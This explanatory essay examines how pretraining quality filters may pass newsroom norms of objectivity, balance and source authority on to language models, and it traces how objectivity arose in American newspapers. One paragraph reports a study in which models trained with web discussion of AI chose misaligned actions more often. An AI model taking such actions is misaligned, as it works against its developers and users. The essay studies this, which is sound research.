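# Quality filters in pretraining and the editorial norms they may pass on to language models

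## What quality filters are and what they are said to pass on

A quality filter is a rule or program that selects pages for a language model's training text by judging their quality. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it learns to do this from trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Developers run software over billions of web pages and keep a small part. They trained many of these filtering programs to recognise good text by using Wikipedia, books and news sites as examples. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) says that such a choice "necessarily implies a value judgment". The people who edit these texts work under rules that require them to keep their own opinions out, report the main sides of a dispute and rely on recognised sources. If filtering passes those rules on to the model,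 they partly explain why a chatbot declines to give its view on a contested question.

### From web crawl to chatbot

Developers train a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether a recipe or a quarrel. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as an assistant with manners and values the developers have chosen.

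*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training text along with its models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The base model then went through a stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, and a final stage on long documents. Post-training used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which answers earn a reward. For the larger of the two model sizes, the base model took about 47 of the 56 days of work and post-training took about nine.

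Most open pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. Large crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs, and lean heavily towards English, according to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so the archive is not a random sample of what people write.

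Much of the crawl is text of little use, such as copied privacy policies, stray code and spam. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion documents and used simple rules to cut these to about 38.8 billion. Limits on length alone removed some 40% of the pool, and rules against clutter and internal repetition removed roughly another third. Deleting duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then used a quality classifier, a filter that has learned from examples of good and ordinary text to give each page a score. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. Most of the discarded documents were therefore removed before any program compared their prose with examples of good writing.

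Other recipes remove more text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, to a sample of Common Crawl. The test for English left 28.2% of the text, the full set of cleaning rules left 13%, and the quality classifier together with the removal of duplicates left 2.1%.

Developers accept such losses because, when computing power is limited, a small clean collection tends to produce a better model. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small filtered collection beat one pass over a larger and looser one. But Mohri and colleagues, experimenting on small slices of the archive, found that large enough models did better with no filter when trained for long enough. They estimate that the full crawl might overtake a filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup>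 arithmetic operations. On this evidence, filtering is a way to save computing power, and a developer with enough of it might one day stop filtering.

### Quality and harm, dialect and register

Developers also use harm filters, which are word lists or classifiers meant to remove obscene, hateful or dangerous text, however well written. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on Common Crawl sentences. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences, though the sample deliberately over-represented cases where the automated systems disagreed. Harm filters can therefore reduce how much text about some groups is used to train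 a model. But they select text by its words and topics rather than by its similarity to Wikipedia or a newspaper, so their effects are poor evidence that editorial norms influence filtering.

Dialect and register are also easily confused. A dialect is a variety of language used by a particular group of speakers, and the one that matters most in this literature is African American Language, the English varieties spoken in many Black American communities. A register is the way people use language in a particular situation, such as a news report, an opinion piece, a set of instructions or forum talk, and one person may use several. A filter can penalise both at once when someone writes informally in a dialect that newspapers seldom print. But unfairness to a dialect and a preference for the register of news are separate findings, and the idea that filters transmit editorial norms rests mainly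 on the second.

The register of training text affects a model in its own right. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted web text by register and trained a small model on each kind. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, descriptions and how-to instructions gave the best models, opinion came fourth, and news did markedly worse. A random mix of registers beat each register alone. These results give a reason to doubt that news is the best training text, though the tests did not measure whether a model takes sides.

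Gururangan and colleagues call both kinds of preference language ideology, meaning a shared and often unspoken belief about which ways of speaking and writing are correct or valuable. In their view, nobody can assemble a training collection without adopting one.

### Three editorial norms and their counterparts in a model

In an invented example, a town council votes to close the public swimming pool. A wire report, which a news agency supplies to many outlets, might read: "The council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the Harlow Road pool, citing repair costs of $1.2 million. Opponents said the closure would leave the east side without a place to swim." Someone who attended the meeting writes on a local forum: "I was there last night and they'd made up their minds before any of us spoke. I taught both my kids to swim in that pool. And I don't believe the repair figure for a second."

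Wire reports follow the objectivity norm, the professional rule that reporters state checkable facts and keep their personal views out. The Associated Press (2024), an American news agency, tells its staff to be mindful of the damage that their expressed opinions may do. Such rules matter because the agency has a wide reach. The Associated Press (2006) claimed that more people got their news from it than from any other source. A model that follows this norm would withhold its own view. A researcher can measure this by asking a few hundred contested questions and counting how often the model declines to answer in its own voice.

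The sentence about the opponents is there for balance, the practice of presenting the main competing sides of a dispute. MPR News' *Ethics Guidelines*, from a public radio newsroom in Minnesota, refer to "considering multiple perspectives, but ultimately presenting fact-based truths", so a side with no facts behind it has no claim to equal space. Under a comparable rule, Wikipedia's editors describe disputes without joining them and give each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. A model does something similar when a user asks only for a verdict on the pool and it gives the arguments for and against closure.

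The report included the $1.2 million figure and attributed it to the council, but left out the resident's doubt about it. This reflects source authority, the standing that leads people to believe some speakers or publishers by default, especially officials and established newspapers. The counterpart in a model is ranking established sources above others. The cleanest test measures source preference. A researcher shows the model identical content under the name of a national newspaper and under that of an unknown blog, and records which version it chooses or believes more often. A positive result needs careful interpretation, because a publisher's name is real evidence of reliability and a sensible reader uses it too.

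All three counterparts are dispositions, or stable tendencies in how a model answers, so a single cautious reply about a swimming pool would not show that a model has any of them.

### The claim as a chain of four steps

For filtering to pass editorial norms on to a finished chatbot, four things have to hold:

1. The reference set, meaning the texts a quality classifier learns to treat as good, carries the norms.
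2. The filter selects text that bears their marks.
3. Training on that text changes the base model.
4. The change survives post-training.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence for the first comes from the history of newsrooms, fieldwork among reporters and Wikipedia editors, and the contents of reference sets. Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy of the web collection used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* were its most common sources, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents. However, the first step has to be checked separately for each filter. The Olmo 3 classifier's examples of good text were chatbot conversations, instruction data and a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, so any norms in those texts did not come directly from a newsroom.

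Audits test the second step by running a filter over texts of known kinds and comparing what it keeps with what it removes. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and applied it to opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. Pieces with first- or second-person pronouns scored about five percentage points lower than pieces without them when other measured features were equal. The forum post about the pool would presumably score slightly lower for the same reason. Ziems and colleagues go further and write that a filter with Wikipedia as its standard will mainly keep neutral, third-person standard English. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

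Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a classifier scores a page higher for being unlike general web text as well as for being like the reference set. In their experiments, stricter filtering usually raised test scores but often made the models worse at predicting the reference set. If that holds generally, the filtered text may be cleaner than the crawl without being much closer to an encyclopedia or a newspaper. Their reference sets consisted largely of questions and answers, explanations and technical material, so it is unclear whether the same is true of news-based filters.

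Testing the third step requires researchers to train two models that differ only in their training text. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* did this with writing about AI. A model trained on text that included ordinary web discussion of AI chose misaligned actions, ones at odds with what its developers would want, on 40% of one set of questions, compared with 22% for a model trained with such discussion removed. So the content of pretraining text can shift behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether its editorial manner can too. An effect of editorial manner would also be hard to measure, because a base model can continue a wire report or a forum post in the matching voice. Filtering might instead alter the voice the model uses by default, when the prompt leaves the choice open.

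To test the fourth step, researchers compare the same model before and after post-training. They can do this with Olmo 3 because its developers released versions from every stage. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the developers mixed instruction-following examples into the last parts of base training, so the base model had already been trained on assistant-style answers. Post-training could also produce a neutral voice on its own, since its designers choose which answers to reward and may well reward even-handed ones. Researchers who test only the finished chatbot therefore cannot tell whether a habit came from pretraining or post-training.

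A filter's effect at each step is the difference it makes compared with the unfiltered crawl. Common Crawl already leans towards news sites and wikis, and many developers add Wikipedia to the training text directly, as the Olmo 3 team did. A model could pick up an encyclopedic manner from either source, even without a filter.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that filters shape models may mean different things. The most modest claim is that some people's text is missing from the training data. If filters discard posts like the one about the pool, the model has less to draw on about what residents saw and said. Audits can show this without anyone training a model. A stronger claim is that the model takes on a style. It would write about the pool closure in the third person, with an attribution in every sentence, even if the user hadn't asked for anything that formal.

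The strongest version of the claim is that the model takes on a norm. Such a model would decline to say whether the council was right, and if asked what the repairs would cost, it would give the council's figure and leave out the resident's doubt. Style and norm don't always occur together. "The closure was a mistake" is good newspaper English but states an opinion, and a model that writes casually in the first person may still refuse to pick a side. Counting pronouns or formal words therefore can't establish that a model has acquired a norm. Testing for one requires asking the model for an opinion or giving it two sources that disagree.

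Newspapers print editorials and columns, so a filter trained on them has had many opinion pieces among its examples of good writing. The high school audit supports this. Every piece there was an opinion piece, and the rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave the largest advantage of any topic to those about Donald Trump and the presidential election, which scored 35 percentage points above pieces about food. The filter scored pieces slightly lower for using "I", but it did not appear to penalize student opinion pieces about politics.

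## How a quality classifier decides which pages to keep

The filter in the high school audit judged text almost entirely by its words, so it could lower a piece's score for using "I". It was a copy of the filter OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020, one of the few that a leading laboratory has described in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild. Later developers kept the basic design but changed the training examples a great deal, and many now look for good text outside newspapers and encyclopedias.

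### The GPT-3 filter, step by step

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and described its filter in an appendix. The filter first turns each page into numbers by splitting the text into words, assigning each word to one of a fixed number of slots and counting the words in each slot. The same word always goes to the same slot, though unrelated words may share one. The counts don't record word order, so "the council sued the resident" and "the resident sued the council" produce the same counts.

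The program then scores the counts by logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart. During training each slot acquires a weight, which is positive if its words help to identify good examples and negative if they help to identify ordinary ones. To score a new page, the program multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

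score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a total of −2.2 gives 0.1. In the invented swimming pool example, "citing" and "Tuesday" might raise the wire report's total, while "kids" and "I" might lower the forum post's. The calculation can't detect that the wire report gave both sides. It can at most detect words that often appear in such reporting, like "opponents" and "said".

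The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages that OpenAI had gathered for GPT-2. The ordinary examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl, which also contains newspaper articles and encyclopedia entries. The program therefore learned to tell curated collections from the web at large, which is only roughly the same as telling good writing from bad. When Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter, they used 80 million words from each of three similar sources and 240 million words from Common Crawl. Their version was right 91.7% of the time on text it had not seen. This suggests that vocabulary alone separates the two groups well, although much of the task may be recognising menus, adverts and spam.

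A simple filter would now keep every page above some cutoff. OpenAI's developers added an element of chance. For each page the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score. In NumPy, the software library they used, these draws start at zero, and the probability that a draw exceeds some value x is (1 + x)<sup>−α</sup>. The developers set α to 9. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives:

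chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)<sup>−9</sup>

A page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept. At 0.5 the chance is 2.6%, and at 0.1 it is 0.3%. Low-scoring pages can still make up much of the result if the crawl contains enough of them. In a hypothetical crawl with a million pages that score 0.1 and 10,000 that score 0.9, the rule would keep about 3,100 of the low-scoring pages and 4,200 of the high-scoring ones, so over 40% of the kept pages would be unlike the reference set. Brown and colleagues said they wanted to keep mostly high-scoring documents while including some that differed from the reference set. They chose α to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

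The value of α sets how strict the filter is. A page that scores 0.5 has a 67% chance of being kept when α is 1 and a 3.9% chance when α is 8. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes an experiment that used six values of α between 1 and 8 to produce training sets of 40 gigabytes each. A stricter filter needs more raw crawl to produce the same 40 gigabytes.

For GPT-3, filtering and the removal of duplicates cut the web crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Duplicates accounted for only a small part of the loss. The filtered crawl supplied 60% of the text in the training mix, an enlarged WebText 22%, books 16% and Wikipedia 3%. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. GPT-3 therefore learned from news articles and encyclopedia entries directly, as well as through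 their influence on the filter.

### How the examples of good text changed

WebText began with Reddit. OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so the collection reflects what those users liked to share. OpenAI did not release it, and the available figures come from its open copy, OpenWebText. Gururangan and colleagues counted the web domains that supplied the most documents:

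| Domain | Documents | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| bbc.co.uk | 116,000 | 1.50% |
| theguardian.com | 115,000 | 1.50% |
| washingtonpost.com | 89,000 | 1.20% |
| nytimes.com | 88,000 | 1.10% |
| reuters.com | 79,000 | 1.10% |
| huffingtonpost.com | 72,000 | 0.96% |
| cnn.com | 70,000 | 0.93% |
| cbc.ca | 67,000 | 0.89% |
| dailymail.co.uk | 58,000 | 0.77% |
| go.com | 48,000 | 0.63% |

At least nine of the ten domains in the table are news organisations, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that mainstream news forms the overwhelming majority of the collection. The table alone does not establish this, because these ten domains supply only about 11% of the documents. Blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news were also common. The news outlets range from Reuters, a wire agency, to the *Daily Mail*, a tabloid, so they hardly share one set of editorial habits.

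Of the three sources of good examples for GPT-3's filter, only Wikipedia applies a neutrality rule to all its text. OpenAI did not say where its books came from, but the rebuilt filter used Books3, whose most frequent authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mystery and children's books. Novelists have no duty to be balanced, and their characters often say "I".

Wikipedia then became the usual standard for several years. Nait Saada and colleagues list it, along with books, as the reference for Google's GLaM and PaLM models and for the open RedPajama collection. For the first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta's developers instead used the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite as examples of good text. This reference set has an unusually direct link to source authority, because Wikipedia's editors had accepted each page as support for a claim. However, the classifier could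 learn only from the text of those pages, without access to the editors' reasons for trusting them.

The developers of DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, chose their good examples from two sources outside publishing. One was a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the other was OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers that language models wrote. Such a filter favors pages that read like a helpful answer, so any manner it passes on is likely to be that of an explainer or a chatbot. If the chatbot's answers are neutral, that may come from the post-training of the older model that wrote them. In that case, a habit taught to one model after pretraining could enter the pretraining of the next.

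*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers of FineWeb-Edu used a language model's ratings instead of a collection of good texts. They had Llama 3 score some 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict the scores, because having a large model read the whole crawl would cost too much. They prompted Llama 3 to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching at school level, with more points for pages that were more relevant to school subjects, better organised and more clearly written.

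The prompt did not mention neutrality, balance or the publisher's standing. A page that argued strongly for one side could score highly if it taught its subject well. But textbooks have their own editorial conventions, such as an impersonal voice and a preference for settled knowledge, so a filter of this kind might favour writing that sounds neutral even if its training data included no newspaper articles.

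### Filters since 2025

Many current filters no longer imitate publishers. Some developers choose examples by testing whether they improve a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models for phones and similar devices, added candidate text to the training of a partly trained model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Text that raised the model's test scores became an example of good text for the classifier. One such test took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The selected text included pages that a language model had rated highly, instruction data, the Reddit explanations, real teaching materials and machine-written text in the style of a textbook.

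This method defines quality as whatever raises test scores. In the team's comparison, models trained on the resulting English dataset averaged 45.9% on nine tests, compared with 44.6% for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 42.3% for models trained on FineWeb, the larger collection without the educational filter. Most of the tests measure knowledge or reasoning, so there is no particular reason to expect a filter tuned to them to favour or avoid a balanced account of a political dispute.

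News still appears in reference sets. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) describes three trial classifiers for Arabic, one of which was trained with SANAD, a collection of Arabic news articles, among its good examples, along with Wikipedia and a general web collection. It correctly classified 65% of 52 pages that people had labelled, half of them good and half poor. Another classifier, trained on Wikipedia and a cleaner web collection, got 90% right. The two also used different ordinary examples, so the result does not show that the news articles caused the lower accuracy.

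The Arabic team's final dataset used neither of them. The team had a language model mark 100,000 pages with the English FineWeb-Edu prompt, after finding that an Arabic translation produced lower marks. Models trained on the resulting selection averaged 34.7% on Arabic tests, compared with 34.0% without a classifier. That gain is small, since repeated runs on the final dataset varied by about a third of a point. But a definition of quality written for English-language schooling now shapes an Arabic collection. English projects also borrow from each other. The cleaning rules for Olmo 3 largely follow those of DCLM, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

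A rating scheme can count against news. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish project, used a language model to score pages under a scheme that gave gambling and adult content 0 and kept advertising below 3. The project first kept only pages that scored 3 or more, but found that most of the discarded pages with a score of 2 were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles. It then lowered the cutoff to let these back in.

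Other developers have split quality into several scores. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of the same name from the Chinese company Meituan. They had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a small model to reproduce its judgements. The model gives each page nine scores, for writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. None is for balance, attribution or the standing of the publisher. The filter drops any page that falls below the threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, and it removed about a third of the documents that had passed the simpler rules. An informal forum post could easily fail on writing or completeness. Because it includes safety, the filter also combines judgements of quality with judgements of harm.

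Li and colleagues criticise filters that rely on a single classifier, saying that they make the text less diverse and push out rarer knowledge. Audits would have to measure how much a filter changes the mix of topics and formats, but the criticism shows that some developers see the problem and design around it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, indicates how far these definitions differ. Reflection wrote its own prompt for judging quality, had a language model label several hundred thousand documents, and trained a small classifier on the labels. It also assembled a test set of difficult pages with clear human labels, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Each classifier's score was how often it ranked a good page above a bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Reflection's classifier scored 0.91, the DCLM classifier 0.65, and the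 FineWeb-Edu classifier 0.52.

Reflection's staff designed both the test and the winning classifier, so the comparison favours their idea of quality. It also tests FineWeb-Edu's classifier on general writing quality, though that classifier was built to find teaching material. Still, the rankings from two widely used filters often did not match human labels. A page's quality score depends heavily on who defined quality, so generalising from one filter to another is risky.

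In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used exam questions, chatbot conversations, instructions and Wikipedia text as good examples. Their contrasting examples were random web pages, which they assumed to be mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". They therefore treated informal prose, like leftover page clutter, as something to train against, which is a clear case of a language ideology built into a filter.

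Little of this evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the most widely used chatbots and disclose little about how they filter text for their current models. OpenAI's account of how it filtered text for GPT-3 is six years old. Findings about open filters may not apply to these companies' products.

### What the score measures

It is natural to assume that a filter trained on newspapers selects pages that resemble newspapers. Nait Saada and colleagues, whose analysis comes from Apple and whose latest version dates from June 2026, show that this is only partly right. Their argument starts from a classifier that has trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary pages and tells them apart as well as possible. For any type of page, let p(good) be its share of the reference set and p(ordinary) its share of the general crawl. If someone draws a page of that type from the two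 groups combined, the probability that it came from the reference set is:

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(ordinary))

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the score by p(ordinary) gives r / (r + 1), where r is p(good) / p(ordinary). The score depends only on r and increases with it, so for a given p(good), a page scores higher the rarer its text is on the ordinary web.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that short news items make up 2% of a reference set and 1% of the crawl, while essays about museum objects make up 0.4% of the reference set and 0.05% of the crawl. News items are twice as common in the reference set as in the crawl, which gives them a score of 0.67. Essays are eight times as common, which gives them a score of 0.89. The essays score higher even though the reference set contains five times as many news items. Under GPT-3's keep rule, an essay would have a 39%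 chance of being kept and a news item 7.5%.

To see whether real filters behave like this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that they had filtered with several reference sets. For each set, they varied the fraction of pages they kept. They then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their loss on the reference set, meaning how badly they predicted its text. If a filter selected pages that resembled its reference set, stricter filtering should have kept lowering this loss.

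Accuracy mostly rose as the filter became stricter, though with a reference set of mathematical web pages it dipped at the strictest settings. For every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, the loss on that set fell under mild filtering and rose again under strict filtering. With two of the sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (a collection of specialist web text), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Beyond a certain strictness, then, the selected pages became less like the examples they were supposed to resemble.

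The curve arose because the filter selected pages that resembled only one part of its reference set, KnowledgePile. When KnowledgePile was split into ten parts by score, stricter filtering kept improving models' predictions of the top-scoring tenth, which looked least like the ordinary web, but made their predictions of the lowest-scoring tenth much worse.

The researchers also tried importance sampling, which picks web pages so that their overall mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca's text better than models trained on classifier-filtered pages but answered the science questions less well, so closely matching the reference set was not what made filtering useful. In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy,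 and one trained after a second round of filtering, which kept only the 1% of pages most similar to the set, reached 53.8%.

These gains depend on a large supply of text. The Apple experiments always left enough pages to train without repetition. Mohri and colleagues found an advantage for unfiltered text when models of 330 million parameters or more passed many times over a pool of only 670 million tokens. The two studies also measured success differently, since Mohri and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted various datasets.

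The Apple results weaken the idea that filters pass on editorial norms by selecting pages that resemble their reference sets. A filter trained on newspapers might mainly remove spam, and so have little effect on whether a model declines to give an opinion.

The same analysis gives evidence against this reading. If the score measured only how clean a page was, training on high-scoring pages should help a model even with messier text. Nait Saada and colleagues first tested this idea by shuffling the words on some pages. Models trained on collections with fewer shuffled pages generally did better, even when the test collection had more of them. This pattern did not hold when the researchers divided web pages by their classifier ranking. Models trained on pages from the middle of the ranking even predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers conclude that the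 score is closely related to similarity of style and subject, and that general cleanliness does not explain it.

Classifiers can also learn features that nobody intended. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web pages, and the classifier trained on them treated shortness as a sign of quality. The bias remained when the researchers chose different examples from OpenOrca, and disappeared only when they matched the ordinary pages to the OpenOrca texts in length. Turki and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on Scandinavian languages and Icelandic ranked French pages in much the same order as one trained on French, with a correlation of 0.88. They could not tell whether it had recognised clear, informative writing or only the formatting that instruction data and Wikipedia text share across languages.

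A filter trained on news could therefore fail to reproduce typical news and still affect the editorial character of the text it selects. Because of the ratio, it would favour the journalism that least resembles the rest of the web. If that means formal reports full of attributions, the selected text might be more detached in tone than the newspapers themselves. But the journalism might equally stand out for its subject matter, such as foreign wars and national elections, in which case a furious column about an election would score as well as a wire report. The Apple experiments did not include a news-based filter, so their results cannot show which is more likely.

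## How objectivity and balance became rules of American newsrooms

Until the 1920s, American journalists had no written rules telling them to quote both sides and leave out their own opinions. For most of the previous century, the typical American newspaper openly worked for a political party. Historians agree on this but dispute why it changed. Some credit the telegraph, some the growth of advertising and city readerships, and others reporters' wish to belong to a respected profession. The cause bears on whether objectivity was a style that publishers adopted because it sold or a duty that reporters came to feel even when it lost them readers.

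### The party press

Some early printers argued for neutrality. In 1731 Benjamin Franklin, then a printer in Philadelphia, wrote that both sides of a dispute deserved a hearing and that printers cheerfully served any writer who paid well. The sociologist Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, interprets this as business caution. Franklin was explaining whose work he would print, and had no rule for how reporters should write, since colonial papers employed hardly any. As the conflict with Britain intensified after 1765, printers found it safer to take sides than to stay neutral.

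Party loyalty then lasted for more than a century. Into the 1880s, Washington correspondents earned extra money as clerks to the congressional committees they wrote about. As late as the 1890s, Schudson writes, a standard Republican paper called its own party's rallies "monster meetings" and often ignored the Democrats'. Parties paid for this support with public money. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2009) cites a Brooklyn law that allowed up to $100,000 for four official party newspapers to print the city's new acts and ordinances.

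*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) measured the decline of this system by recording how daily papers in 152 large American cities described themselves in trade directories. The broad count below includes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic", and the narrow count leaves them out.

| Year | Independent dailies, broad count | Independent dailies, narrow count | Independents' share of circulation, broad count |
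|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 11% | 11% | 26% |
| 1880 | 30% | 26% | 53% |
| 1890 | 35% | 26% | 51% |
| 1900 | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| 1910 | 45% | 34% | 52% |
| 1920 | 62% | 40% | 73% |

Whether a newspaper was labeled independent or partisan is weak evidence of what it printed. Petrova notes that independent papers differed from party papers more in who controlled their bias than in how biased they were, because editors of independent papers could print what they liked. The *New York Sun*, an independent paper, broke a bribery scandal in 1872 under headlines that included "The King of Frauds" and "Colossal Bribery".

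Gentzkow and colleagues therefore also compared how newspapers covered two scandals fifty years apart. The *Sun*'s story was about Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company. A congressman had distributed its shares to leading politicians, nearly all Republicans. Four of eight papers loyal to the Republican president, Ulysses Grant, only alluded to the incriminating letter in the first weeks, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The loyal papers used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of an article, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers.

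The later scandal, Teapot Dome, began in 1922, when another Republican president's administration leased naval oil reserves to private companies. The researchers found that by then papers of any party almost never used "lie" or the editorial "we". Partisan papers had adopted this detached style but still chose their news by party. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks.

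That kind of selection took much longer to fade. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, searched the text of 414 long-lived papers for references to each party's people, institutions and events. The gap between Republican and Democratic papers narrowed gradually over the whole century, nearly as much after 1920 as before. Differences in loaded language disappeared sooner. When Franklin Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, his opponents' phrase "court packing" made up about half of the relevant mentions in Republican papers and 30% in Democratic ones. When Harry Truman proposed national health insurance in 1949, his opponents' phrase "socialized medicine" made up about two-thirds in both. Some of those articles will have quoted critics of the plan, but papers that no longer differ by party are not necessarily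 neutral, since they may all have adopted one side's words.

### One report for papers of every party

An older explanation is that objectivity began with the wire services. New York newspapers founded the Associated Press in 1848 to share the cost of news by telegraph. A service that sells the same report to Republican and Democratic papers has a reason to leave opinion out, and because telegraph companies charged high rates, it also had a reason to keep sentences short and plain. Newspapers might then have copied the style.

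The best evidence that wire services made news less biased comes from Donald Shaw, who studied Wisconsin newspapers' coverage of presidential campaigns between 1852 and 1916. Between 1880 and 1884, the share of stories that came by wire rose from 47% to 89%, and bias fell sharply. Non-wire news also became less biased later, which Shaw attributed to imitation of the wire stories.

Schudson points out that Shaw's figures are also a problem for the theory. Between 1852 and 1880 the wire's share had already risen from nothing to 47%, yet bias had gone up slightly. Bias rose again between 1888 and 1892. In the 1884 election, several prominent Republican papers refused to support the party's candidate, James Blaine, and this alone could have lowered the measured bias. Newspaper prose around 1900 was also not especially lean, in his reading. Reporters sent romantic dispatches from the war in Cuba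 and wrote sarcastically about politics at home. He admits that this last point rests on his own browsing and not on a systematic count, but the timing of Shaw's figures is a serious problem by itself.

### Advertising, paper and bigger cities

The economic explanation has better data behind it. Between 1870 and 1910 the real price of newsprint fell from 25 cents a pound to 5 cents, while faster presses and growing cities allowed a single paper to reach far more people. Gentzkow and colleagues model a publisher who must decide whether to print a story that embarrasses the paper's own side. Printing it attracts C extra readers, each of whom brings in a in advertising revenue and costs c to supply with a copy. The story also has a political value θ, which is negative if it hurts the paper's side, and r is the weight that the publisher, or a politician paying the publisher, gives to politics.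 The paper prints the story if:

C(a − c) + rθ > 0

Suppose, with invented figures, that a story would attract 1,000 extra readers worth one cent each. The publisher gains $10 by printing it, and will suppress it only if avoiding the political damage to its party is worth more than that. In a city where the same story attracts 20,000 readers, suppressing it costs $200. Bigger markets, cheaper paper and richer advertisers all increase the profit a publisher loses by suppressing a story to protect its party.

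Consistent with this, independent papers gained most in the cities that grew most. If the link is causal, population growth accounts for about a third of their rise in circulation. The economist James Hamilton made a similar case in *All the News That's Fit to Sell*, and found that independents had a larger share of readers in bigger cities. The news-industry site Nieman Lab quotes his example of the *Sun*, which assured advertisers in 1880 that its only guide of policy was common sense.

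City size is only a rough measure of advertising revenue, so Petrova looked directly at advertising rates, using papers from 1880 to 1885. Papers were more likely to be independent where rates were higher, but this could be because independent papers were able to charge more. To rule that out, she used Massachusetts towns' restrictions on outdoor advertising and handbills, which affected local advertising rates. Such rules spread after an 1873 scandal, unrelated to party newspapers, over a patent-medicine slogan painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. Higher rates still predicted independence when she used only the differences in rates that the restrictions explained.

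Petrova also found that advertising money alone did not make papers independent. County seats, where local governments had printing contracts to give out, had fewer independent papers than other towns in the same county, even though the seats were larger and had higher advertising rates. New papers were more often partisan if they started in the presidential election years of 1880 or 1884. Among weeklies, independents had smaller circulations than party papers, so they are unlikely to have chosen independence to win the largest audience.

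The economic account also doesn't easily explain the table's figures for 1880 to 1900. Daily circulation in these cities rose from 0.25 to 0.45 copies per inhabitant and newsprint kept getting cheaper, yet the independents' share of circulation fell from 53% to 42%. Schudson thinks loud partisanship was probably the most profitable course in those years. William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* were both loudly partisan and led the market. The independents grew fastest in the 1870s and the 1910s. Gentzkow and colleagues connect the first period with disgust at the Grant administration's scandals and the second with the Progressive movement's campaign against party machines.

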